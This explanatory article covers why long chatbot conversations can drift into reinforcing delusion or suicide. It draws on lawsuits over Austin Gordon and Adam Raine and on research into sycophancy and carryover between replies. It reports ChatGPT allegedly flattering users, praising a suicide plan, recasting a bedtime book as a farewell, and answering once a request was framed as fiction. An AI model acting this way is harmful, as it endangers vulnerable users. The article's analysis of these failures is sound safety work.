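# How long chatbot conversations reinforce harmful exchanges with vulnerable users, and what can interrupt them

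## What is different about a long conversation with a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. People use chatbots for recipes and computer code, and also for company and help with their mental health. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a safety test for chatbots, cites a figure of one in eight adolescents and young adults in the United States who use them for mental health help.

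Most chatbot conversations are short, but some run to hundreds or thousands of messages over days or weeks. In a number of these, the chatbot has gone along with a delusion, or with talk of suicide or violence, that it would probably have redirected if the user had opened with it. How a conversation's history comes to reinforce a harmful exchange, and what could interrupt it, both depend on the fact that the model processes the entire conversation again every time it replies.

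### How a chatbot produces a reply

A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot. A session is one conversation, from its first message to its last. The model itself retains nothing between turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the program around the model has to send the earlier conversation along with every new message. The guide uses the example of a knock-knock joke, in which the model can interpret a bare name only if the same request includes the "Knock, knock" and "Who's there?" that came before it.

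When a user sends a message, the program adds it to the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply. The context also includes the company's standing instructions, the earlier turns and anything the program has retrieved from memory. The model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, a mechanism called attention weighs how much every part of the context matters to the choice. The finished reply is then added to the context too. When a user sends a 200th message, the context already contains 199 earlier messages from the user and 199 replies from the model.

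A chatbot continues from the earlier replies in a conversation, whether or not it wrote them. In an experiment on delusional conversations, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, took a 116-turn dialogue between one OpenAI model and a researcher playing a vulnerable user, and gave it to five other models as if it were their own conversation history. The format of such a request doesn't show a model which replies it wrote and which someone else inserted. Similarly, a bad answer at turn 40 is still in the context at turn 400 as one more passage to continue from, and nothing marks it as bad unless the user or the chatbot has since corrected it.

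The context window is the maximum size of the context. The original ChatGPT's window held 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, and the model could not use anything older. The 116-turn dialogue takes up about 30,000 tokens. At that rate, the original window would have held about 16 turns, while the million-token window of several current models holds nearly 3,900. Long shared histories between a person and a chatbot are therefore quite recent, and Nicholls and colleagues argue that the delusions now associated with chatbots could not have taken their present form without such histories.

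A large window does not bring perfect recall. Anthropic's *Context windows*, another guide for developers, warns of "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the text grows. When a conversation nears the limit, a chat product may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary (compaction). Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, suggested in Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* that the summary could preserve odd behaviour from earlier in the conversation, especially if it concerns how the user likes the chatbot to treat them. The summary might leave out a single worried remark from the first day.

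A new session also doesn't always start without information from earlier ones. Memory, as chatbot companies use the word, is information that a product keeps from one session and supplies in another. ChatGPT first had it in April 2024, as short notes that the system usually wrote only on a clear cue, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the product began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, in which a background process condenses many conversations into a regularly updated picture of the user, so that new ones "start from shared context rather than from scratch". OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the system doesn't keep every detail or search the history for every reply. Users can also turn memory off. If they leave it on, a new conversation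 can still reflect the preferences, and perhaps the preoccupations, of an old one.

### What the history does to the next reply

Models adapt to patterns in their context without any change to their weights, the numerical settings learned in training. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model shown three English words with their French translations will usually translate a fourth. In conversation, the same ability lets a chatbot pick up a user's vocabulary, tone and assumptions about where the talk is heading. The research that Nicholls and colleagues review indicates that this material influences models more as it accumulates, in some cases enough to override patterns from their original training. This adaptation usually makes a chatbot pleasant to work with, but models adapt to bad patterns as well as good ones, including a context full of delusional claims.

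Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. It can appear in a chatbot's first reply, whereas in-context learning needs some material to work from. Nicholls and colleagues use Jain and colleagues' 2025 distinction between agreement sycophancy, which is open praise and assent, and perspective sycophancy, in which the model adopts the user's way of seeing things. A model can show either without the other. Perspective sycophancy is presumably harder for a user to notice, and a long conversation gives the model more of the user's perspective to mirror.

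Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to respond with care to people in trouble, is supposed to withstand both. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer in supportive language. It also trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. Other safeguards are separate from the model. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, block replies that go against the safety training, and a reminder suggests a break during very long sessions.

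An invented, harmless example shows how these forces can conflict. A woman training for her first marathon asks a chatbot, "Should I do the long run tomorrow?" If this is her first message, a sensible reply is yes, if she has rested and nothing hurts. But suppose it is her 200th message, and in her 40th she mentioned that her shin had ached for a week, which the chatbot wrongly put down to ordinary soreness. They have since developed a running joke, "no days off", and the chatbot has ended a few dozen replies with it. A cheerful "No days off!" would best fit the conversation so far, but the chatbot should now tell her to skip the run and have somebody look at her shin.

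Both answers depend on earlier turns in the conversation. A chatbot that ignored those turns would be no safer, because it would miss the mention of the shin. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes a similar point about people in crisis, whose requests can look ordinary in isolation but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress.

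### The gap that short tests leave

Researchers have mostly measured chatbot safety with tests too short to catch harmful spirals, which often run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin (2026) observes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that most mental health tests grade a single reply, often the last one, and that newer tests with several turns tend to use five. Five turns are enough for some early warning signs to appear and few enough for people to label reliably, and longer tests cost more to run. Nicholls and colleagues put the usual length of multi-turn studies at 8 to 20 turns, which is still far shorter than many harmful spirals.

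Belli and colleagues give two reasons why length matters even if the model does not get worse during a conversation. First, a person may mention suicidal thoughts only after many turns, in passing or indirectly, so a test that stops early would miss the remark. Second, a reply that is acceptable once can do harm if the chatbot keeps repeating it and never addresses the risk. Their test simulates conversations of up to 30 turns, each without memory of the others. This is a clear advance on grading single replies, but it is still far from simulating weeks of daily use with memory switched on.

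Training can leave a similar gap if a model learns to redirect people in crisis mainly from short examples. It then has little training in doing so after 200 friendly messages, when in-context learning makes it more likely to continue the conversation's existing pattern. It is uncertain how much of the problem this explains, because that depends on which conversations a company trained its model on.

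OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. In a statement on helping people in crisis, published on 26 August 2025, it wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, a user who brings up suicide early on gets the number of a crisis line, but much later in the same long exchange receives a reply that the safeguards should have prevented. That month, a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. A company facing a lawsuit has little to gain from such an admission, which makes it good evidence that the failure happens. OpenAI did not say how often it happens or after how many messages.

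In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced boundary-violating material late in a long session with the journalist Kevin Roose. According to Morrin, Microsoft then acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and it temporarily limited session length.

OpenAI has since reported improvement. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) states that the company's latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations that it had selected because they were likely to produce failures. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further gains in conversations where the risk becomes clear only gradually. In both cases, the company tested its own models against its own standard of a safe reply.

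### Vulnerable users, and how common signs of crisis are

A vulnerable user is a person whose age, mental state or isolation makes a harmful reply more dangerous, whether or not the system has that information. Teenagers are the obvious group, and OpenAI applies stronger protections to minors. It is much less clear which adults are vulnerable. The cases of chatbot-associated delusion that Nicholls and colleagues survey include people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, people who were using stimulants, and people who were isolated or sleeping badly, as well as people with no psychiatric history.

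No list of diagnoses would identify everyone at risk, and someone who was well in the first week of a conversation may not be in the third. OpenAI describes a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels invincible and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. The company said that ChatGPT, as it worked in August 2025, might have missed the danger and encouraged the idea by showing curiosity about it. Reading the conversation more closely helps only up to a point. Morrin warns that no one can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript, because two people can write much the same words in very different conditions, and psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say least.

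The best-known figures on how often signs of crisis appear come from OpenAI's October 2025 post, which gives only percentages. The last column applies them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a number that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced earlier that month (ABC7 News, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*).

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
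|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | about 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.2 million |

Papers from the spring of 2026 still relied on these estimates. By then ChatGPT had more than 900 million users. If the shares had held steady, the first row would have grown to about 630,000 people and the second to 1.35 million, but nobody outside the company can check whether the shares did hold steady. For Claude, Nicholls and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues (2026) found comparable rates of severe "reality distortion potential", roughly the risk that a conversation leaves someone with a false picture of the world.

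These numbers are uncertain, and OpenAI called them an initial analysis that might change materially. The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. Cases this rare are also hard to count accurately. Suppose that 10 users in 10,000 are in crisis, and that a detector catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 20 people, and half of them will be false alarms. OpenAI accepted some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. It also counted signs in text, which fall well short of a diagnosis.

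Even accurate figures would not show whether chatbots cause crises. Delusional beliefs and suicidal thoughts are not rare in the general population, so any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis, including some who opened it because they were in crisis. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet separate the cases that chatbots caused from those that they worsened or merely accompanied. The estimates also don't measure how the chatbot responded. A person who tells ChatGPT about a suicidal plan counts towards the 0.15% whether ChatGPT steers them to a crisis line in its next reply or goes along with the plan after three weeks of conversation.

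Settling the matter would take evidence about people as well as text. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases as they arise, consenting patients donate their transcripts, and researchers link them to health records, including hospital admissions and episodes of self-harm. Supervised experiments could then test how a chatbot's degree of sycophancy, or its way of ending a conversation, affects the people who use it.

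## How can a shared metaphor carry a harmful exchange forward?

Some of the most detailed public accounts of long, harmful conversations come from lawsuits, in which one side chooses what to quote. In several of these lawsuits, a user and a chatbot allegedly came to refer to death by a private phrase that would look harmless to anyone else. In the clearest example, the phrase grew out of a conversation about a bedtime book. The user was Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado who died by suicide in the autumn of 2025.

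### Austin Gordon and *Goodnight Moon*

Gordon started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly to write silly stories and make up inside jokes with his partner, Megan Jones. Two replies in 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* show how the chatbot's manner changed. On Valentine's Day 2024, Gordon told it that he loved it, just to see the response, and it answered that it appreciated him too. In 2025, it answered that it loved him too. Between those dates, in May 2024, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which the company soon found too sycophantic.

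Most public information about what followed comes from the complaint that Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026), a Futurism reporter also read all of Gordon's last long conversation. Gray alleges that her son came to confide in ChatGPT about his mental health, although he was also seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist. By the end of 2024, he called it Juniper and it called him Seeker. In April 2025, he asked whether it knew him better than anyone else on the planet. It said it did and promised not to leave. Gray partly blames ChatGPT's memory, which she says stored personal details and brought them into later conversations to deepen the intimacy.

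The names outlasted a change of model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then quickly brought it back after many users protested. On 12 August, Gordon greeted GPT-4o as Juniper. ChatGPT called him Seeker, said it had felt the separation too, and complained that the newer version had tried to speak its lines without loving him as it did. GPT-4o could write as Juniper again because the name was back in its context, along with whatever the product supplied from memory, not because it had been waiting for him.

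On 28 August, two days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, Gordon asked ChatGPT about the boy's death. It first dismissed the story as rumour. When he produced evidence, it condemned the language in Raine's chats as a false intimacy that deepened isolation. Gordon replied that those chats sounded like his own. ChatGPT agreed that closeness like theirs was what could go wrong, and assured him that it was aware of the danger. This described the risk accurately but had no visible effect on the conversation that began six weeks later. A model can evidently describe a harmful pattern well when discussing it and still continue that pattern in its own exchanges with the user.

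The later conversation began on 8 October and was eventually titled "Goodnight Moon", after one of Gordon's favourite childhood books. In Margaret Wise Brown's 1947 picture book, a young rabbit says goodnight to the things in its bedroom. Gordon asked ChatGPT to help him understand what the end of consciousness might be like, and it described death at length as neutral and painless. When he said the conversation had started as a joke about the state of the world and had changed him, ChatGPT told him he had reached something sacred.

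Gray alleges that ChatGPT also gave the book a new meaning. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide* cites passages from her complaint in which ChatGPT presented the bedtime ritual as a farewell and as a child's first rehearsal for dying. On 9 October, it helped Gordon rewrite the text around details of his childhood and troubles. Gray calls the result a "suicide lullaby".

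Over the following weeks, Gordon and ChatGPT kept referring to death by gentler names, such as "quieting" and "quiet in the house", no longer explaining them. At one point ChatGPT told Gordon that it was sane to prefer such an ending. The conversation reached 289 pages in about three weeks, and Futurism found a single mention of a suicide hotline in it. Gray also alleges that her son told ChatGPT that he did not want to die. His last message, on 28 October, consisted of the phrase and the title of the book. He left notes asking his family and friends to read that conversation.

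The published accounts differ slightly on when the conversation ended. Futurism's dates put the last message five days before the police found Gordon's body on 2 November, while Courthouse News and CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* put it three days before. OpenAI told CBS News that the death was a "very tragic situation", that it was reviewing the filings, and that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. A month later, OpenAI asked the public in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to reserve judgment on all such cases, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Neither statement addresses the book or the phrase.

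### Adam Raine and the limits of a complaint

In Gordon's case, an outside reporter at least read the whole last conversation. The Superior Court of California (2026) has since coordinated Gray's case with Adam Raine's. There are more numbers for Raine's case, but most come from the two sides of the lawsuit.

Raine, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, he was telling it about his loneliness by late autumn, and in December he told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming. By March 2025, he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. He allegedly told it about several suicide attempts before he died on 11 April.

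The lawyers allege that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system, a classifier that scores messages for risk, flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

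OpenAI first offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). In its November court response, the company argued that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objected that the complaint included "selective portions" of chats that needed more context. The family's lawyer, quoted by PolitiFact, maintains that ChatGPT "pushed him along" on the night he died.

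Both sides' counts could be correct. A reply that urges someone not to die by suicide mentions suicide, and so does the full name of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The 1,275 mentions therefore include an unknown number of warnings. ChatGPT's replies also tend to be much longer than a teenager's messages, which could raise its count. But 100 referrals would have done little good if ChatGPT then continued the conversation as before, which Raine's parents allege it did.

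The Washington Post found 74 warnings in account data that the family's lawyers had shared, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure may be larger partly because it also includes suggestions to contact trusted people. Raine's father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, according to a New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. People who read only the most widely quoted exchanges would probably not realize the chats included those messages.

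A complaint can create this impression by what it leaves out, even if every word in it is accurate. In one exchange, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project quote ChatGPT's harmful answer at length but replace the reply before it with a bracketed note that ChatGPT initially resisted and provided crisis resources. In another, Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where somebody would find it and stop him. The complaint quotes ChatGPT asking him not to, then, after an ellipsis, proposing that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. The missing words could make that reply look better or worse.

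The conversations in lawsuits are also an unrepresentative sample, because families sue over the ones that ended in disaster. Courts don't collect conversations in which a similar phrase kept coming back and the user recovered. Gordon's 289 pages are likewise one conversation from more than two and a half years of use. Records like these can show that a pattern occurred, but not how likely it is to lead to harm.

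OpenAI has publicly objected that the quotations are selective, not that they are false. More context might explain how ChatGPT came to write them, but it is hard to imagine any context that would make them good replies to a suicidal 16-year-old.

### What a recurring phrase can do

A private metaphor between a person and a chatbot could hide their meaning from others, let the person pretend to be talking about something else, recall earlier exchanges, and reinforce a sense of closeness, but the evidence for these effects is uneven. A couple's private joke can work in the same ways. For example, a couple who want to leave a party might tell each other that somebody ought to feed the parking meter. The other guests don't catch the meaning, and the couple can pretend they are talking about a car. The words also bring back the terrible party where they first used them, and the joke reminds them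 that they are close enough to have one.

A shared metaphor may slip past a filter. A classifier can learn common euphemisms for suicide from its training examples, but not a meaning that one user and one chatbot recently made up. Gordon's last message contained no word for death or self-harm, so a classifier that scored it alone would have been unlikely to flag it. This is an inference, because nobody has published the scores for his conversation.

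The closest thing to a measurement comes from Raine's case. His parents' lawyers allege that the system scored the last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations, at 0% for self-harm risk after months of explicit messages. A system that scores each item without its history will have trouble with metaphors as well as photographs. The case is also a reason not to overstate the role of concealment, because the system allegedly flagged hundreds of his messages and the conversation continued anyway.

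Other complaints contain phrases that would be just as hard to catch, because people use them every day about ordinary things. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, came to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), he alleges that the exchanges led him to attempt suicide in order to "come home". Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes the words in which ChatGPT allegedly promised to meet him there. In a separate suit over the death of Alice Carrier, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o titled chats about suicide attempts "Trying Again Together".

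There is better evidence that a model can treat a real intention as fiction. In the March 2025 exchange with the bracketed note, ChatGPT at first resisted a question from Raine. When he said that he was building a character, it thanked him for clarifying and answered. His parents' lawyers allege that ChatGPT had suggested this excuse itself, by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. OpenAI has argued in court that Raine used such pretexts to get around its safeguards. On either account, a claim of fiction was enough to change the reply.

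The lawyers add that ChatGPT answered despite having the full history of Raine's suicidal thoughts, but this may overstate what the model could read. OpenAI had stored the history, but in March 2025 ChatGPT's memory still consisted mainly of short notes. The extracts are dated but do not show which messages belonged to the same session. If the earlier messages were missing from the context, part of the fault was that the product did not give them to the model.

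In April, Raine allegedly described a suicide plan without claiming it was fiction, and it was ChatGPT that compared the plan to a story. On 6 April, it praised the plan as poetic and likened his clarity to that of someone planning a story's ending. The next day, when he explained why he wanted to wait for the first day of school, it called the timing symbolic and compared that day to a final paragraph. By this point, the comparison was affecting what counted as a good reply, because ChatGPT was responding to the plan as a reader might admire a coherent, symbolic ending when it should have tried to stop him.

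GPT-4o did not write out any reasoning before replying, so nobody can check whether it had classed the plan as a kind of story. Some other models write a reasoning trace before they answer. In one trace from DelusionEval (August 2026), a test of how models handle delusional conversations, Alibaba's Qwen model justified a reply as true "within the narrative". That standard is sensible for a novel, but a user in a delusional spiral believes the narrative is real. If the reply omits the qualification, the user reads it as plain confirmation.

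The trace is direct evidence that a model has produced this justification at least once. It is weaker evidence that the justification led to the answer, since a written trace does not always reflect what determined the answer. In Gordon's case, the confusion is only a possibility. Rewriting a picture book is an ordinary creative task, and ChatGPT may have handled his request as one.

A short phrase can also refer back to a long passage. By late October, "quiet in the house" stood for many pages in which ChatGPT had described death as painless. While those pages remained in the context, the model's attention mechanism let it draw on them whenever the phrase came up. If the product had dropped or summarised the oldest pages, later uses of the phrase would have remained, possibly without the one mention of a hotline. Either way, Gordon did not have to make the case for dying again, and ChatGPT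 had no new argument to challenge.

Some users have tried to exploit this effect deliberately. Moore and colleagues (March 2026), in a study of chat logs, describe a user who pasted a ritual message into new chats to restore a chatbot's personality. The user expected a short text to bring back a whole manner of speaking, and presumably it had seemed to work before. However, a new session has no earlier passage for a phrase to recall, so the pasted message has to describe the personality itself, or the chatbot's memory of earlier chats has to supply the rest. This example is therefore good evidence that people carry rituals from one session to another, but only indirect evidence about what Gordon's phrase did inside a single session.

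Researchers could test whether the private phrase itself has an effect by giving a model the same long history twice, once with the phrase and once with plain words in its place, and comparing the next replies. Nicholls and colleagues' method of giving a prepared history to several models would suit this test. Until someone makes such a comparison, the claim that the phrase adds to the effect of the surrounding conversation remains an inference from how these models work.

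The user also sees a private phrase as a sign of closeness. The transcripts clearly show that Gordon felt close to ChatGPT, and his last message suggests that the phrase mattered to him. They cannot show that a chatbot using blunter language would have had less influence over him. But a shared way of speaking can make the safe reply sound like an intrusion. In Raine's last conversation, ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was not there to use therapy buzzwords, or to tell him that he mattered the way a poster in a school counsellor's office would. This separated much of the ordinary language of help from the way the two of them talked, so any later reply in that language would have broken the tone, and perhaps also the trust.

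### Why chatbots should still understand metaphor

Chatbots should still be able to use metaphor with users who are suffering, because people in pain turn to images when literal words are inadequate or too frightening, as they often are. They say that grief is heavy, or that they are drowning at work. Someone who cannot yet say that they are thinking about suicide may say that they want everything to go quiet. Belli and colleagues observe that people often mention such thoughts indirectly. If a chatbot answered every dark image with a refusal or a hotline number, some users would stop sharing them, and the chatbot would lose what may be its only warning.

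Gordon's own chats contain a kinder metaphor. After he broke up with Jones for the last time in 2025, he told ChatGPT that he wanted her back, though it was probably a bad idea. In the reply that 404 Media quotes, ChatGPT agreed that it was a bad idea for now, told him that he was not a bad person for wishing otherwise, and offered to hold his confusion with him. The advice sounds reasonable. The more worrying part of the reply is its literal promise that he could keep talking to it whatever he did.

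Whether an image is harmful can also depend on what follows it. When Raine said in December 2024 that the possibility of suicide calmed him, ChatGPT told him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project present this as a step towards his death. A good therapist might have used the same image, then asked how often he thought about suicide and whether he had a plan. The extract includes no such question, though the full reply may have.

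A filter that blocked "Goodnight Moon" would interrupt many parents and teachers, and a user in crisis could evade it within minutes by inventing another phrase. Courthouse News reports that Gray has asked the court, among other measures, to make ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when it turns to suicide. The system would first have to detect that the conversation was about suicide, which would have been difficult with her son's last message.

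A clinician who heard "quiet in the house" from a patient could ask whether it meant sleep, time away from other people, or death. The question keeps the patient's image but invites a plain answer. A chatbot could easily ask the same question on the first page of a conversation, before the phrase had a settled meaning. By page 250, asking would be harder because the context would contain dozens of the chatbot's own replies accepting that meaning, each an example for the next reply to follow.

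## Why does one harmful reply make the next more likely?

A chatbot's earlier replies can serve as examples for its later ones. Researchers call the result a carryover effect, meaning that a behaviour is more likely to appear in one reply because it appeared in an earlier one. This causal link is hard to establish. When a chatbot gives two bad replies in a row, the first may have led to the second, or the user may have asked two questions that the chatbot handles badly anyway.

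*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly refusal, sycophancy and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) persist through a conversation. The effect of a single reply is large at first but fades within a few replies, so a decline that lasts for a hundred turns must have a further cause.

### Counting what follows what

Simhi and colleagues used three models that anyone can download (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B) and two datasets for each behaviour. The refusal datasets, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, contain requests that a model should mostly decline. The hallucination datasets contain general-knowledge questions. In one sycophancy dataset, the user claims expertise and makes a false claim, such as that the Tropic of Capricorn meets the African coast in Angola (it is Namibia). The sycophantic reply agrees. In the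 other, the user gives a correct answer but says they are usually wrong, and the sycophantic reply fails to confirm the answer.

For each model and dataset, the researchers generated 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns. They generally count a question and its answer as one turn, so this appears to mean 20 questions. To imitate a conversation that stays on one subject, they ordered the questions so that each followed a similar one. Every conversation opened with a sample exchange, which in the refusal datasets showed a refusal. Software labelled the replies by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers checked 900 labels by hand and found that 6.5% were wrong.

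They analysed the labels as a Markov chain, a mathematical description of something that moves between states, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. This chain has two states, because a reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't. Counting how often each state follows each other state gives four probabilities, which together form a transition matrix. These are the averages for the three models on SORRY-Bench:

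| | Next reply refuses | Next reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After a lapse | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A lapse here is any reply that isn't a refusal, so some lapses are harmless. For example, Qwen gave a general answer to a Do-Not-Answer question about how the company Bloomberg protects its data.

If earlier replies made no difference, the two rows of the matrix would be the same, and the two numbers on the diagonal (0.90 and 0.67) would add up to 1. Their sum, called the trace, is 1.57. The extra 0.57 equals the gap between the chance of a refusal after another refusal (0.90) and after a lapse (0.33). Every matrix of this kind has two eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the chain develops over time. They add up to the trace, and the first is always 1, so the second is 0.57.

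Refusal had the highest traces, at 1.57 and 1.59. Sycophancy came next, at 1.33 for the self-doubting user and 1.14 for the self-declared expert, and hallucination had the lowest, at 1.13 and 1.12. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave broadly similar results on sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers left refusal out for these two models because the companies' own filters would have interfered.

The relative change can be large even when the trace is low. When the user claimed to be an expert, a model agreed with the next false claim 11% of the time if it had just corrected the user and 25% of the time if it had just agreed. The claims were trivia, but a user in a delusional spiral also confidently makes one false claim after another, and a chatbot that is more than twice as likely to agree after agreeing as after correcting would be bad for that user.

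### How quickly the effect of one reply fades

The SORRY-Bench matrix also gives the chance of a refusal several replies later. It is 84% two replies after a refusal and 52% two replies after a lapse. The gap between the two chances is 57 percentage points after one reply, and each further reply multiplies it by 0.57. It is therefore about 32 points after two replies, 6 points after five (78% and 72%), and less than half a point after ten. The model ends up refusing about 77% of the time, however the conversation began.

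Adding up the gaps over all later replies gives 0.57 / (1 − 0.57), or about 1.3. One lapse therefore leads to an average of 1.3 more later lapses than a refusal at the same point would, however long the conversation continues. A run of lapses lasts about three replies on average.

A chain like this can produce streaks but not a long decline. The chance of a refusal levels off after about ten replies, so it is about the same at reply 20 as at reply 200. If a conversation keeps getting worse for a hundred turns, the probabilities themselves must be changing. If, by the hundredth reply, the chance of a refusal had dropped to 0.80 after a refusal and 0.15 after a lapse, the model would settle at refusing about 43% of the time. Accumulated content could cause such a shift, as could a user becoming more distressed or insistent. Simhi and colleagues could not have seen this shift in their matrices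 because they pooled replies from all positions in the conversation.

In a test using higher-order chains, which take several earlier states into account, the second-last and third-last replies also affected the next one, though much less than the last reply did. The test compared, for instance, three refusals in a row with two refusals that followed a lapse. A longer streak is therefore somewhat harder to break. But a chain based on only the last three replies still settles to steady long-run probabilities, a little more slowly than one based on the last reply alone. The test doesn't show whether a hundred older replies, each with a tiny influence, could together have a large effect.

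### How much of the persistence is only the topic?

Because Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, the streaks could come from the questions rather than from the model's earlier replies. Even a model that ignores the conversation history could produce them. Suppose it refuses every question about weapons and half the questions about insults, and that half the conversations are entirely about weapons and the other half entirely about insults. After a lapse, the subject must be insults, so the chance that the model refuses the next question is 50%. After a refusal, the subject is more likely to be weapons, and the chance is 83%. The trace is then 1.33 (0.83 + 0.50), even though earlier replies have no effect on later ones.

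The researchers ran two further analyses. In one, they shuffled the questions, so consecutive questions were usually unrelated. In the other, which they ran only on Llama, they used a pool of just 200 questions, so the same question came up in different conversations, sometimes after a reply that showed the behaviour and sometimes after one that didn't. The table gives the gap between the two rows of the matrix, in percentage points.

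| Dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different history (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (refusal) | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Do-Not-Answer (refusal) | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-doubting user (sycophancy) | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Self-declared expert (sycophancy) | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| Natural Questions (hallucination) | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| TriviaQA (hallucination) | 12 | 1 | 3 |

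Simhi and colleagues take the shuffled results to mean that carryover needs a coherent conversation. That may be true, but shuffling would also break up streaks caused by the topic, so this analysis can't separate the two explanations. The repeated questions suggest that most of the persistence in refusals came from the topic, though the comparison is rough because the first column averages three models and the last covers one. The gap for sycophancy shrank much less, so the paper's finding that refusal persists most strongly may not hold under a proper control for topic.

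Conversation history still has some effect. Among questions that Llama received more than once in the main experiment, about one in ten on SORRY-Bench and one in six on Do-Not-Answer got both a refusal and a lapse. The models always chose their most probable next token, so an identical context would have produced an identical reply, and something in the earlier conversation must have caused the difference. It could equally have been the previous question or the previous reply, because both differed.

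When someone talks to a chatbot about death for three weeks, a streak of bad replies could come from the subject or from the chatbot's own earlier replies. The streak does the same damage either way, but the cause affects how to fix it. Removing the earlier replies from the context should help if they caused the streak, but a chatbot that handles the subject badly will keep doing so even with a clean history.

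### Experiments that change only the earlier reply

Researchers can test the effect of an earlier reply on its own by planting it in the history and changing nothing else. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pigeonholing* with 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. They first asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a yes or no many times to find each model's usual answer, which the models departed from less than 5% of the time. The models switched sides in 18% of replies when the history contained the opposite answer as the user's opinion, and in 28% when it contained that answer as the model's own earlier reply.

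Neither the topic nor the user's opinion can explain this difference. Discussions of sycophancy usually concern the user's influence on a model's answers, but here words attributed to the models themselves influenced their answers even more. If the same is true of delusions, a user's false claim would influence the chatbot more once the chatbot had repeated it.

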